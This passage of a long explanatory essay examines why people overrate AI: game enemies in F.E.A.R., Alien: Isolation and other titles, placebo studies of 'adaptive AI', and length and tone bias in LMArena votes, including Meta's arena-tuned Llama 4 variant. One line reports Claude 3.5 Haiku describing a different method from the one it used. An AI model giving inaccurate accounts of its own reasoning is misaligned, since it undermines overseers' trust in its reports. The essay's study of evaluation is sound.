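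In the same study, whether characters attacked or surrendered had a larger effect on ratings than whether they matched expectations. The researchers report this effect as an interaction between appearance and expectedness, which is equivalent in this design because attacking is expected of soldiers and unexpected of civilians. It accounted for about 13% of the variation in "competent" and 12% in "knowledgeable", compared with 2% each for matching expectations. The published test results do not give the direction, but attackers probably scored higher. In an earlier experiment from 2024, by the same three researchers and a colleague, characters whom people saw as more aggressive scored higher on performance, which combines the same two items.

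Neither behaviour requires more intelligence than the other. Running forward and shooting is about as simple as a script can be. An enemy's job in a shooter is to beat the player, so it is reasonable to call one that attacks more competent at that job, but it would be a mistake to take this as a sign of general ability.

Attacking made no significant difference to ratings on the item "intelligent", but Bungie found a large difference when it asked about intelligence in Halo. The Ubisoft volunteers saw every character for one short encounter, so the dangerous ones had no chance to show more behaviour than the others. If danger alone has little effect on ratings of intelligence, it is somewhat more likely that Hale's explanation is right and tough enemies seem more intelligent because they live longer and do more. This inference is weak because watching a silent video is very different from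 fighting for an hour.

In the second experiment, participants at Ubisoft's Paris office played two missions before rating the same videos. One group met only the expected kinds of character, another met only attacking civilians and surrendering soldiers, and a third met a mixture. The second group adapted and became more willing to shoot at people in civilian clothes, while the third became less certain about whom to shoot. The groups then differed in how predictable they found the characters in the videos, but not significantly in any of the five intelligence ratings. The small effect of expectations on "intelligent" did not reappear. Whether a character attacked or surrendered accounted for 19% of the variation in "competent", more than in the first experiment.

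### Length, confidence and format in ratings of language models

People who compare language models also tend to reward things other than ability. The best-known source of such comparisons is LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score R for each model, chosen so that model A beats model B with a probability of about 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

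The visitor often cannot tell whether an answer is correct, especially if they asked because they didn't know, but they can always see how long it is and how neatly it is laid out. *Does Style Matter?* (2024), by Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who worked on the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds four terms to the statistical model that produces the scores, for the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The statistical model then estimates how much each difference sways voters, and scores the language models as if their answers had the same style.

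Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are otherwise equal, an answer that exceeds its rival's length by one standard deviation more than usual has about a 56% chance of winning. This advantage is modest in a single vote, but it adds up over thousands of votes when the leading models are close together. With style control, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

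Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledged that length might correlate with real quality. A model that works through a problem step by step writes more and is also more likely to be right, so correcting for length could take away credit the model deserves. Halo's tough enemies raise the same problem, since they may have looked better partly because they really did show more behaviour.

An answer's apparent confidence also affects how people judge it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo instructed language models to answer more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to check the answers for errors. The crowdworkers caught fewer factual errors when the answer sounded confident. Style control does not correct for this because it measures only length and formatting.

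Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not to the version people could download. Readers of the voting data noticed that the experimental version's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. Meta had fitted a model to the arena, the reverse of Bungie's approach of fitting the arena to its characters.

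LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. It changed its rules, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for people to judge for themselves, and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, told the *Financial Times* the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

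Style control was already available, and it moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. Most of the gap between that version and the one ranked 32nd therefore came from something other than length and formatting. Tone is the obvious candidate, and LMArena named it as an important factor, but the two versions were different models and may also have differed in ability. Running both on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that have to pass tests, would show how much of the gap remains when tone doesn't affect the score.

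## F.E.A.R. (2005): soldiers that appeared to coordinate

F.E.A.R. is a first-person shooter that Monolith Productions released in 2005. The player fights squads of soldiers, mostly inside offices and industrial buildings. Reviewers and players praised the soldiers for working as a team, especially for flanking (attacking from the side). A GamesRadar critic warned that staying in one place triggers "a rapid flank-and-flush operation". One player wrote on a forum that the soldiers not only give each other orders but "actually DO what they're told!"

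Jeff Orkin, who designed the game's AI, repeated that comment in a 2006 conference paper and answered that it was "all smoke and mirrors". That is true of the orders but not of everything the soldiers did, and Orkin explains in the same paper which parts were real.

### What the planner did

According to *Planning for millions of NPCs in Real-Time* (Prévost, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), F.E.A.R. was the first video game to use a planner to generate its characters' behaviour during play. The planner controlled a finite-state machine with only three states, which moved a character to a place, played an animation, or played an animation attached to an object. Orkin regarded the third state as a version of the second, since all that game characters do is "move around and play animations". The hard part is deciding when to switch states and where to go, and the planner made those decisions in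 F.E.A.R.

Suppose a soldier with a loaded gun has seen the player but is not at a cover position. Its goal is to kill the player, and the planner searches backwards from that goal. Two actions achieve it, Attack and AttackFromCover, but the second requires the soldier to be at a cover position. For each unfinished plan, the planner adds the cost of the actions so far to the number of conditions still unmet, and it continues with the plan that has the lowest total. If every action cost 1, Attack would score 1 + 0 = 1 and AttackFromCover 1 + 1 = 2, so the soldier would stand in the open and shoot. But Attack actually costs 5, so the totals are 5 and 2. The planner therefore continues with AttackFromCover and finds that GotoNode, which moves the soldier to cover, meets the missing condition.

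Sometimes the only cover is a table that the soldier has to tip over first. The plan then has four steps: go to the table, flip it, get behind it and fire. Its total cost is 4, still lower than the cost of attacking in the open. Orkin imagined longer chains, such as starting a generator to power a crane that drops a container to hide behind. With the costs in this example, that plan would cost at least 6, more than attacking in the open, so the soldier would attack instead.

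The planner also let characters with the same goals behave differently. Orkin gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy, and put each in the same level. The soldier walked around until it saw the player and then opened fire. The assassin, which can make itself nearly invisible, clung to a wall until it spotted the player, then jumped down and attacked with its fists. The rat only patrolled, because none of its actions could kill the player and so the planner found no plan for that goal.

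In the most impressive demonstration, a soldier plans to run up to the player and hit them, but the player shuts the door and holds it. The soldier kicks the door, it stays shut, and the program records that this way is blocked. The soldier then makes a new plan, goes round the side of the office and dives in through a window. The program produced this sequence without a script, using a general method of finding actions that lead to a goal and a record of what had already failed.

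### How much planning there was

Monolith later released much of the game's code. For *Game AI Planning Analytics* (2014), Jacopin modified it to log every plan the characters made. In about 3 hours and 45 minutes of play, the planner produced 6,679 plans containing 9,781 actions, or about 1.5 actions per plan. More than a third of the plans consisted of the same two steps, going to a spot and using an object there. The longest plans were for patrolling, not fighting. The planner made 393 plans for a single rat, many of them after the player had left it behind in a tunnel.

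These figures show that the soldiers weren't planning many moves ahead, but the planner still made them flexible by making a new plan whenever the old one failed. The blocked-door episode would appear in such a log as a few plans of one or two actions each. Jacopin did not record the characters' goals, so we can't tell from the log how often several plans in a row were attempts at the same goal.

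The planner worked well partly because it considered only one target and one weapon at a time and described the situation with a short, fixed list of facts. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 6.2*, argues that constant replanning was practical because of this simplicity and would not work "in our everyday world of complexity and contingency".

### Four squad behaviours

The planner controlled individuals. A separate and much simpler program, the squad coordinator, grouped soldiers who were near one another and could run one of four behaviours for each group:

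- **Get-to-Cover:** soldiers without good cover move to some while one squad member fires at the player to keep them pinned down.
- **Advance-Cover:** soldiers move to cover closer to the player, again while one of them fires.
- **Orderly-Advance:** the squad moves in single file, with each soldier covering the one in front and the last facing backwards.
- **Search:** the squad splits into pairs, which go through the rooms of an area.

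The coordinator found soldiers to fill the roles in a squad behaviour, sent them orders and checked their progress. Each soldier weighed its order against its other goals. If a grenade landed nearby, a soldier would flee instead of staying to protect a teammate, and the squad behaviour would fail.

Orkin said that the game also had complex behaviours for flanking, coordinated strikes, retreats and reinforcements. A page later he took this back: "we actually did not have any complex squad behaviors at all". Players had seen what looked like all of these behaviours, and Monolith had advertised some of them. GameSpot's *F.E.A.R. Designer Diary #2*, which Monolith's staff wrote before the game came out, promised soldiers who would fire to protect teammates "moving into position to flank or charge you" and who would call for backup when pinned down. This was a fairly accurate description of what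 players would see and hear, but it was misleading about what the program could do.

### How a soldier ended up at the player's side

Orkin's two papers give enough detail to follow an apparent flanking attack from beginning to end. Two soldiers are firing from cover. The player shoots at one of them from an angle its cover doesn't block, so the coordinator starts Get-to-Cover, ordering the exposed soldier to move and the other to keep firing.

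The exposed soldier already has a list of nearby cover positions that might be usable given where the player is. The program updates this list several times a second and sorts it by distance from the soldier. If the only position left is on the other side of a solid wall, the soldier goes around the wall and comes out on the player's flank.

It looked to the player as if one soldier was keeping them busy while another crept round to attack from an unexpected direction. The coordinator did assign one soldier to fire while the other moved, but no step in the process looked for the player's side. The second soldier ended up there because it was going to the only cover it knew about.

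Pincer movements came about in much the same way. Advance-Cover sent each soldier to cover that was closer to the player, and if there was an obstacle in the middle, some went left and others right, so they closed in from both sides. Retreats arose similarly.

The soldiers would rarely have done any of this in an empty hall. Monolith's level designers scripted individual soldiers only for the story. Their job was to build spaces with plenty of furniture to hide behind, windows to dive through and several ways into each room. A critic at Vice called the main setting, a company headquarters, one of the most absurdly laid-out office buildings in any game, with odd rooms that seemed to exist only as places to flank from. He thought the layout "left the AI no choice" but to make moves that looked tactically sound. According to bit-tech's *Ten Years On*, players could appreciate the soldiers' decisions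 only because each arena had clearly visible options.

So some of the tactical knowledge was in the level layout. A designer who puts a side door next to a good hiding place has decided in advance that an enemy will come through it, even though the program chooses which one and when. Bungie had likewise chosen arenas that suited Halo's enemies, but F.E.A.R.'s layouts went further because they turned an ordinary search for cover into a recognisable manoeuvre.

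### Lines chosen after the decision

Craig Hubbard, one of the game's designers, recalls in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Dark Signal* that players at first "weren't picking up on all the cool things the AIs were doing", so the team made the soldiers call out their behaviour. Orkin later turned this into a rule, "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen", in the handbook chapter *Combat Dialogue in FEAR*.

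The barks had no influence on what the soldiers did. The program picked lines to match a behaviour after the coordinator had chosen it. The forum player heard an order, saw a soldier carry it out and inferred that the order had caused the action, when the coordinator's earlier decision had caused both. People can make the same mistake with language models' accounts of their own reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, did an addition using one method and described a different one.

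Monolith preferred conversations to announcements because conversations made the soldiers sound like a team. Instead of having a wounded soldier cry out, the developers had a teammate ask how it was and the soldier reply. They had to attach these lines to the code by hand, with a lot of trial and error, because the dialogue system was separate from the planner and lacked its information. Orkin mentions the problem of a soldier asking a friend "What's your status?" just after an explosion had torn off the friend's limbs. A mistake like that helps an evaluator see that the question was not a real request for information, since someone who wanted to know would have looked first.

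Other lines explained why a soldier failed to act. A soldier who stays put under fire looks stupid, so the program had it shout "I've got nowhere to go!" The line was true because the program had found no better position. Players saw a trapped soldier instead of a malfunctioning one, although the soldier's behaviour was exactly the same.

The line about reinforcements was different, because Monolith had not built any way for soldiers to summon help. The last survivor of a squad would say that it needed reinforcements, and the player would carry on through the level, meet the next group of enemies and assume that these were the reinforcements.

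Wardrip-Fruin points out that many of the barks did reveal what was going on inside the program. When he heard one soldier ask "Do you see him?", he knew that they had lost track of him, and when he had hidden well he heard them receive the order to search. Players may mistake a sophisticated system for a simple one if it gives them no sign of what it is doing, and he thinks the dialogue solved this problem, which is the opposite of the ELIZA effect. A player who treated the barks as a commentary would usually have been right, but the reinforcements line shows why each kind of statement needs its own check.

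### Was the flanking fake?

The soldiers in F.E.A.R. can't hear each other, but a coordinator gives them matching orders. It has one soldier fire because another needs to move, and it makes sure that no two head for the same cover. Some explanations overcorrect by calling the soldiers independent. Thompson, in *History of AI in Games*, writes that no two soldiers know the other exists and that they act "entirely independently". He is right that they don't communicate, and he does say that the game hands out goals that fit together, but soldiers who are given such goals are not acting independently. Most people would call an army coordinated even if its soldiers never spoke to each other and took all their instructions by radio from one commander.

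The flanking had a real effect on players, because shots from the side hit people who are hiding behind a wall. It was also more than a coincidence, since Monolith had built both the rules and the rooms. But players were wrong to infer that the soldiers intended to flank them. A soldier with that goal should try another way to the player's side when the first one fails, and should pass up closer cover to get there. F.E.A.R.'s soldiers had only the goal of killing the player, which they pursued by one route after another in the blocked-door example.

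Unplanned behaviour can mislead in smaller ways too. Orkin's team, including the person who wrote the code, was surprised to see soldiers turn their heads to watch grenades land at a safe distance. The actions for escaping danger did not apply so far away, so the planner had fallen back on one meant for investigating noises, which looked like natural curiosity. A developer's surprise is therefore poor evidence that a system has acquired a new ability, because an old action in a new situation can also be surprising.

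Players also had little chance to notice the planner, the most general part of the system. Orkin writes that developers remember F.E.A.R. for its planner, while players remember the squads. Many people told him that the soldiers reminded them of the marines in the 1998 shooter Half-Life, and he was disappointed that seven years of work had made so little difference. He had also conceded that older techniques could have produced any single behaviour in the game. The planner's advantage was that developers could add new behaviours without hand-writing connections to the old ones. Late in development, the team made a flying drone by combining a ghost's movements with a soldier's shooting, and players could not have told how little work it had taken.

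### Experiments that would tell

An evaluator who had never read Orkin's papers could have tested what the soldiers were doing. The table lists three experiments, each with the result expected if the soldiers obey shouted orders and try to flank, and the result expected if Orkin's description is correct.

| Experiment | If they obey shouts and try to flank | If Orkin is right |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the spoken lines in the code | Soldiers stop working together | Soldiers move exactly as before |
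| Add good cover near the exposed soldier, on its own side of the wall | It still goes the long way round | It takes the nearer cover |
| Block the way round the wall | It looks for another route to the player's side | It uses any other cover it knows of, or stays put |

The first experiment has to be done in the code, because muting the game would remove the lines only for the player, and the soldiers would still hear them if they were listening. But if players who heard nothing rated the same soldiers as less coordinated, the difference would measure how much of the impression came from the dialogue.

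The second test is the most informative about flanking, because it separates two reasons for moving that normally take a soldier to the same place. It would need repeating in several rooms, since a single soldier might take the nearer cover for some other reason. The third test is easy to misread, because a soldier that finds another route after the player blocks its path shows only that it can replan, which the door example already established. The relevant result is where the soldier ends up when good cover is available somewhere other than the player's flank.

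A player can test the claim about reinforcements without seeing the code by waiting in place after the last soldier calls for help. More soldiers should arrive if the call works, but if it is only a line of dialogue, nobody will come until the player moves on.

Keeping the soldiers alive for longer would also be worthwhile. In a comment below his essay, Wardrip-Fruin cites a slide from Orkin's talk that gives an enemy's estimated lifespan as 12.23 seconds. Within that time, a soldier who loses its cover and runs to another position looks resourceful. If the player kept spoiling its cover for a minute, it might run back and forth between the same two places and look indecisive. Longer lives may have made Halo's enemies seem cleverer, but they might have made F.E.A.R.'s soldiers seem less clever, because players would have seen the same few behaviours repeat.

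## Alien: Isolation (2014): a monster that appeared to learn

Alien: Isolation is a horror game by the British studio Creative Assembly that recreates the mood of the 1979 film *Alien*. The player crosses a failing space station while a single alien hunts them. They can distract it or scare it off but never kill it, and it kills them with one attack. The alien had to stay convincing for a campaign of 12 to 18 hours, whereas a soldier in F.E.A.R. had to look clever for about 12 seconds.

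The alien seemed to get smarter as the game went on. Before release, lead designer Gary Napper said in PCGamesN's *How Creative Assembly designed Alien* (2014) that the alien "ends up learning" from the tools players use against it. Lead AI programmer Andy Bray explained what was really happening in a 2016 talk, and Tommy Thompson described the details in Gamasutra's *The Perfect Organism*.

### A director and a creature

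Two programs control the alien. The first, called the director, always has the player's position and sets the pace of the game. The second runs the alien's body and receives only what the alien's simulated senses detect. The director occasionally sends the alien to the player's general area but never passes on the exact position, so the alien still has to find the player.

The director keeps a "menace gauge", an estimate of how much pressure the player is under. The gauge rises when the alien is a short walk away, when the player can see it, and when it appears nearby on the player's motion tracker and could reach them quickly. An alien in the next room with no quick way through is less of a threat, so it raises the gauge more slowly. When the gauge peaks, the director sends the alien to a neighbouring area or up into the air vents, which gives the player a rest and a chance to make progress.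 If the gauge then stays low for long enough, the director sends the alien back.

Thompson later examined the alien's senses using tools by the developer Matt Filer for modding, or altering, the game. In AI and Games' *Revisiting the AI of Alien* (2020), he describes four fields of view, from a long one straight ahead to a short, very broad one. A signal builds up while the player stays in view, and the alien can attack when the signal passes a threshold. Sounds work similarly, with gunfire registering much faster than footsteps. The signals also fade, so the alien can lose track of someone. Players can also lure it away with a noise. These are good mistakes in Isla's sense, like those of Halo's enemies.

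The alien seems to think partly because of how it moves. When it searches an area, it takes a longer route than necessary between a set of points and sometimes doubles back. The developers designed it this way so that it would seem to be rechecking or doubting itself.

Presentation mattered too. Creative director Alistair Hope recalls in MCV's *A tiger in the office* that an early version, set in brightly lit grey rooms, felt flat. The team spent a couple of days adding sound, lighting and scenery, without changing the alien's code. When the alien next caught the person playing, everyone watching jumped. This was one group of colleagues, and their reaction shows what made the alien frightening rather than what made it seem intelligent, but viewers could easily mistake a demonstration with better lighting for one with a better AI.

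### What players worked out

Švelch's *Should the Monster Play Fair?* examines how players on three internet forums explained the alien, mostly before they could have known about the director. Players soon noticed that the alien seemed to know where they were. Some called it "psychic". Others thought that it teleported or that an invisible tether kept it near them. According to Bray, the alien teleports only twice in the campaign, both times to appear in a cutscene. The tether was a better guess, because modders later found settings that affect how far the alien wanders from the player. An article on Game Developer listed "smell" among the alien's senses, as a loose name for its tendency to always stay close. That describes the behaviour well enough but credits the alien with something the director does.

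About a week after the release, a player who was probably a programmer got much closer to the truth. This player argued that "something" had to be sending the alien over from time to time, because otherwise it would meet the player much less often. The argument works because it relies on the frequency of encounters rather than on any single uncanny one.

Some players called this cheating, while Gamasutra says the alien never cheats. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "the alien". The creature's own program doesn't have the player's position, but the game as a whole has it and uses it. An evaluator measuring how well the alien tracks people has to discount the director's help, just as an evaluator of a language model has to ask what information the harness supplied.

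A player can test whether the alien is using hidden information by hiding silently somewhere it couldn't have seen them enter, noting where it goes over a long period, and repeating this in many hiding places. If the alien relies only on its senses, its route should be unrelated to the player's location. If the director is steering it, its visits should cluster around each new hiding place, especially after a long quiet spell.

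Anyone who can change the code can run a more direct test by giving the director a false position and seeing whether the alien searches there instead. They could also switch the director off and measure what changes, which evaluators call an ablation. Modders tried something similar with *Unpredictable Alien*, which loosened the tether. Some players found the alien more natural, but the mod seemed to break other parts of the game, and it was hard to tell whether it worked properly. The alien's behaviour depended on the level maps and on code that modders couldn't reach, so changing one setting did not isolate one cause.

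### Responses written in advance

The alien's behaviour tree has more than 100 nodes, and some of its branches are locked when the game begins. For example, the alien starts searching lockers or crawling into the smaller vents only after the player has escaped several times by hiding in them. Creative Assembly wrote the locker search before the game went on sale, and the player's habit only determines when it starts. But a player who has relied on lockers for hours will naturally think the alien has learned to check them.

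Bray stressed that nothing leading to the player's death ever unlocks a branch. Otherwise the alien might keep getting stronger because of a mistake the player never identified. This is considerate to the player, but it is an odd way for a predator to learn, since a predator would learn most from a successful kill. Some branches also unlock at fixed points in the campaign if the player hasn't triggered them by then, so the alien can acquire a new habit without any experience that would explain it.

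Players could also mistake ordinary variation for learning. The PCGamesN interviewer noticed that after each player death the alien appeared from a different place and behaved differently. If the preview version followed Bray's rule, the alien had learned nothing from those deaths and was probably reacting to small differences in what the player did.

The flamethrower is a harder case. It drives the alien away at first but becomes less effective with use. MCV describes this as the alien learning that the weapon isn't so frightening, while Hope explains it as a design rule: every action should carry a risk or drawback, so no tool should work every time. Both descriptions have some merit. According to AI and Games, the program records whether the alien has met the flamethrower before, and this affects later attacks. The alien may hiss from a distance, set an ambush in the vents or come from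 another angle.

So the alien does have a memory, and its experiences change what it does. PC Gamer's *Alien Isolation is way too long* says that the alien "can adapt to player behaviour", which is true in a limited sense, because experience can only select among responses the developers had already written.

### A creature that learned from feedback

In Black & White, a 2001 game by Lionhead Studios, the player is a god who raises a creature and can stroke or slap it after it acts. *Artificial Intelligence in Games* (Wexler, 2002) reproduces an example from Richard Evans, the game's chief AI developer, in which a creature has attacked nine towns and received feedback on each attack.

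| Town attacked | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Four friendly towns, with weak, medium or strong defences | −1.0 each |
| Enemy, weak defences, Celtic | +0.4 |
| Enemy, medium defences, Greek | +0.2 |
| Enemy, medium defences, Aztec | 0.0 |
| Enemy, strong defences, Norse | −0.2 |
| Enemy, strong defences, Greek | −0.4 |

The program turns these episodes into a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in "attack" or "don't attack". It looks for the questions that best sort the episodes into groups with similar feedback. It measures this by entropy, which is higher when the feedback within the groups is more mixed. The first question is whether the town is friendly, because every friendly town scored −1.0 and no enemy town scored below −0.4. For enemy towns, the next question is how strong the defences are. The creature will attack weakly defended towns and leave strongly defended ones alone.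 The feedback on medium defences was mixed, so for those towns the tree includes a further question about the tribe.

This tree covers towns the creature has never seen. The creature would attack a weakly defended Norse enemy, for example, though there was none among the nine. Lionhead's programmers supplied the possible actions, the features to compare and the method for building the tree, but they didn't decide which towns the creature would attack. If a player stroked it for attacking friends and slapped it for attacking enemies, it would learn to attack friends. The player's behaviour in Black & White therefore affects what the response is, whereas in Alien: Isolation it affects when a response appears.

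That difference suggests a test. One player hides in lockers constantly, another never does, and they compare the alien's behavior at the same point in the campaign. If the alien searches lockers in both games, progress through the campaign probably triggered the behavior. If it searches them only in the first player's game, the player's history matters, but that still doesn't establish learning, because repeated hiding could have unlocked a behavior the designers had already built.

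The second step is to change what the behaviour achieves. Once the alien has begun searching lockers, the player stops using them, so every search fails. An animal that had learned the habit from its results would gradually give it up. The alien would probably carry on, since Thompson describes branches unlocking but not locking again. In Black & White, the player would similarly start slapping the creature for attacks they used to reward with a stroke. The attacks should become rarer, though perhaps not immediately, because the earlier episodes may still influence its behaviour.

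Teaching the creature something arbitrary, such as attacking Greek towns but sparing Aztec ones, would be even more convincing, because no designer would have had a reason to prepare that in advance.

In the complaints that Švelch collected, players objected to the director, which gave the alien information it hadn't found for itself, but none objected to the locked branches that made it appear to learn, perhaps because they expected a clever animal to learn. People are less likely to check an illusion that matches their expectations.

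### Hidden bonuses in Civilization

Computer opponents in strategy games often get extra resources, with or without extra information. Civilization is a turn-based series in which players build up rival civilisations. Soren Johnson, who developed AI for the series, explains in Game Developer's *GD Column 7* (2009) that because people can take as long as they like over each move, the games give computer players discounts on units, buildings and technology, which grow with the difficulty level. Players have rarely minded, because the effect is too small to notice in any one turn, but it adds up over a game. A hypothetical 20% discount on everything would let an opponent buy 25% more with the same income.

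Other advantages made players angry. In the first Civilization, the computer could create free units in parts of the map the player couldn't see. It also occasionally got a Wonder instantly, though these special buildings normally take many turns to complete. Players would accept losing the race for a Wonder to an opponent with steady discounts, but not to one that got it all at once.

Players also objected to fair tactics. In Civilization III, computer players sold technology to poor neighbours for whatever gold those neighbours had, a tactic the developers had copied from human players. The computer civilisations all ended up at about the same level of technology, and people concluded that they had formed a cartel against the human. For Civilization IV, the developers weakened trade between computer players to avoid giving this impression.

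Johnson's other example is Puzzle Quest, a game about lining up coloured pieces. About 2% of the time, three new pieces fall into a matching row by luck and score again. Many players were sure the computer was arranging this for itself, although the developers repeatedly said it wasn't. In fifty drops, the chance of at least one lucky match is about 64%, so almost everyone who plays for long will see the computer get some.

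Johnson concludes that on questions of fairness "the player is always right", which is sensible advice for a designer. But the discounts drew few complaints even though they were a real advantage, and Puzzle Quest drew many about an advantage that didn't exist. An evaluator therefore has to find out what each side was given rather than rely on how fair the contest feels.

Some developers disclose when the computer player gets bonuses or penalties. *Fairness in computer AI*, a forum post by a developer of Galactic Civilizations II, lists the game's eight difficulty levels and says that at the sixth, "Intelligent", the computer uses its best algorithms with no bonuses or penalties. The developers wanted it to beat 95% of players at that level. A win there is evidence about how well the program plays, whereas a win at the eighth level may owe more to its extra resources.

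A difficulty level that sounds moderate may still give the computer advantages. In the forum thread *AI Cheating*, a player quotes Dave Mark's notes on a 2008 talk by Johnson, which list advantages that computer players kept at Civilization IV's "Noble" level, including paying nothing to support their units and being exempt from inflation. This account is third-hand, but it is a good reason to check the rules one by one. The evaluator can then run the same program against the same opponents, with and without its bonuses, and see how many fewer games it wins without them.

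## Don't Starve (2015): players who perceived an AI that was not there

The alien in Alien: Isolation reacted to players, though they were wrong to think it was learning. In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) tested what players perceive when they are told that a game adapts to them but it doesn't. In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, and the placebo effect is the improvement that comes from expecting it to work. In these experiments, the placebo was a short description of an AI.

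The game was Don't Starve, which came out in 2013. The player's character starts in the wild with nothing and has to gather food and materials, build tools, and survive monsters and the dark. The game randomly generates a new map for each round.

### Two rounds, one of them "adaptive"

In the first experiment, 21 students, 18 of them men, practised for five minutes and then played two 20-minute rounds. The experimenter told them that one round had a standard AI and the other had an adaptive AI, which would change the game world to match the player's skills. The script was deliberately vague about what would change. Both rounds were actually ordinary random games, and some players had the "adaptive" round first while others had it second.

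After each round, the players filled in a questionnaire that measures immersion on a scale from 31 to 155. The average was 119.86 for the "adaptive" round and 111.90 for the other round. If the description had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one experiment in 90 (p = 0.011). The clearest differences were in how mentally involved the players felt and how far they lost touch with their surroundings. Denisova and Cairns suggest that players may have thought harder about the game because they were trying to work out what the AI was doing.

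Eleven players found the "adaptive" round harder, ten found it easier, and none found the two rounds equally hard. One player wrote that the AI "put me into a safer environment", and another noticed that "when low on health there were more flowers around". A third met monsters too early and concluded that the AI was there "to make me adapt fast or die". A fourth approached a lone spider on the first night but did not follow it when it ran away. When three spiders charged on the second night, this player took it as a change of tactics.

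Two random maps always differ, so one round was bound to have more food nearby or more monsters. The experimenter had already given players an explanation for any difference. If the "adaptive" round was easier, they could conclude that the AI was helping them because they were struggling, and if it was harder, that it was challenging them because they were playing well. The split of eleven to ten is about what coin tosses would produce, but each player saw only one outcome and had an explanation for it.

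A better test would let people play several rounds without telling them which were adaptive, then ask them to guess. If the game never adapted, they would be right about half the time. With access to the program's records, an evaluator could also check whether food appeared more often near starving players than near players who were doing well.

Ten players answered that the game had learned from them and adapted, and five that it had not. Denisova and Cairns also write that all the players were convinced by the end that an AI was adapting to their play. This is hard to reconcile with those five answers, so it is not entirely clear how many believed in the AI. Every player was surprised to learn that there was no such AI, though two who had studied AI said they had been sceptical.

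Knowing about adaptive AI seemed to make players somewhat less susceptible to the description, which raised immersion much more among those who had never heard of it. However, only five of the 21 players had never heard of adaptive AI.

### One round, two groups

Playing two rounds side by side encourages people to look for differences and makes it easy to guess which answer the experimenter wants. In the second experiment, 40 new players therefore played only one round each, with the experimenter out of the room. Half had heard the same description of adaptive AI, and the other half had heard nothing about it. Average immersion was 124.15 for players who had heard the description and 116.00 for the rest (p = 0.019), almost the same gap as before.

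The players also rated how far they agreed with statements about the game, from 1 to 5.

| Statement, in brief | Told about adaptive AI | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The game generated content according to my behaviour | 3.40 | 2.55 |
| The challenge matched my skills | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| The game changed when I did very well or badly | 3.20 | 1.90 |
| The game generated what my character needed | 3.90 | 3.05 |
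| The game did not respond sensibly to me | 1.90 | 2.15 |

The description raised the first four ratings, but the difference in the last could easily be due to chance. Even players who had not heard the description gave an average rating of 3.05 to the statement that the game generated what their character needed, so some of the attribution happened without prompting.

The stories in this experiment were vaguer because no player had a second round to compare with the first. One player gave the best answer available: "it's a random environment so difficult to tell if it's changed".

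The second experiment doesn't rule out a wish to please among the players, since one group still knew what they were supposed to notice. The other group heard nothing, so hearing about any special feature might have had the same effect as hearing about AI. Adding a group that heard about an improved weather system, for example, would help to separate the effect of AI from that of any special feature. The participants in both experiments were students, mostly men, playing a single game.

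The main outcome was also immersion, which isn't a judgement of intelligence. The ratings in the table are closer to one, but they are about whether the game responded to the player, not how clever it was. Immersion doesn't necessarily mean enjoyment either. Denisova and Cairns write that the players who expected adaptive AI enjoyed the game more, but the averages they print show the reverse, 4.25 for that group and 4.60 for the other. The difference could be due to chance.

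### Claimed and real adaptation together

If a game really adapts its difficulty, telling players so might add nothing, or the adaptation might disappoint players who had expected more. Denisova and Cairns (2019) tested this in *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games* by separately varying whether players were told the game adapted and whether it did.

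In their first study, 120 people played a 90-second shooting game called *Nightmares*. For half of them, the countdown ran slower or faster depending on how well they were doing. In each half, a third of the players heard nothing about this, a third heard that the timer adapted, and a third heard exactly how. Both the adaptation and the information raised immersion, and neither seemed to alter the effect of the other. The adaptive timer accounted for about 16% of the variation in immersion and the information for about 8%.

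The players with the full description were clearly more immersed than those who had heard nothing, even when the timer was an ordinary clock. Describing the feature in detail therefore did not break the illusion, although a specific claim is easier to check. Players had little chance to check this one because they were busy shooting zombies and the changes in the timer's speed were too small to notice.

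The information also changed how well people played. Players who had heard nothing averaged 336 points, those who knew only that the timer adapted averaged 408, and those who knew how it adapted averaged 384. Politeness towards the experimenter might explain higher questionnaire ratings, but not higher scores. Some players said they had tried to use the timer to their advantage, so they may simply have been trying harder.

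The second study used a longer game, *Trick or Treat*, which set the difficulty of each level by how many sweets the player had collected on the previous one. Sixty people played for 20 minutes and answered the immersion questionnaire halfway through and at the end. The claim accounted for about 15% of the variation in immersion and the real adaptation for 16%. The effect of the claim had not faded by the end, though 20 minutes is short compared with the weeks people spend on some games. This time the claim made no significant difference to how many levels people completed. Familiarity with the idea of difficulty adaptation made no significant difference to immersion either, so the protection seen in the first experiment may not be reliable.

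If a studio announces an adaptive feature and immersion rises, the announcement could have caused half or all of the improvement. In Denisova and Cairns's study, the feature did have an effect of its own, which they could measure because they compared players who had heard the same description.

### Sham AI outside games

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people scrambled words to solve, supposedly with an AI's help. One group was told that the AI made the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. A second was told that it used a webcam to judge their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions. A third was told that the puzzles were not adjusted. All 255 people in the analysis got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

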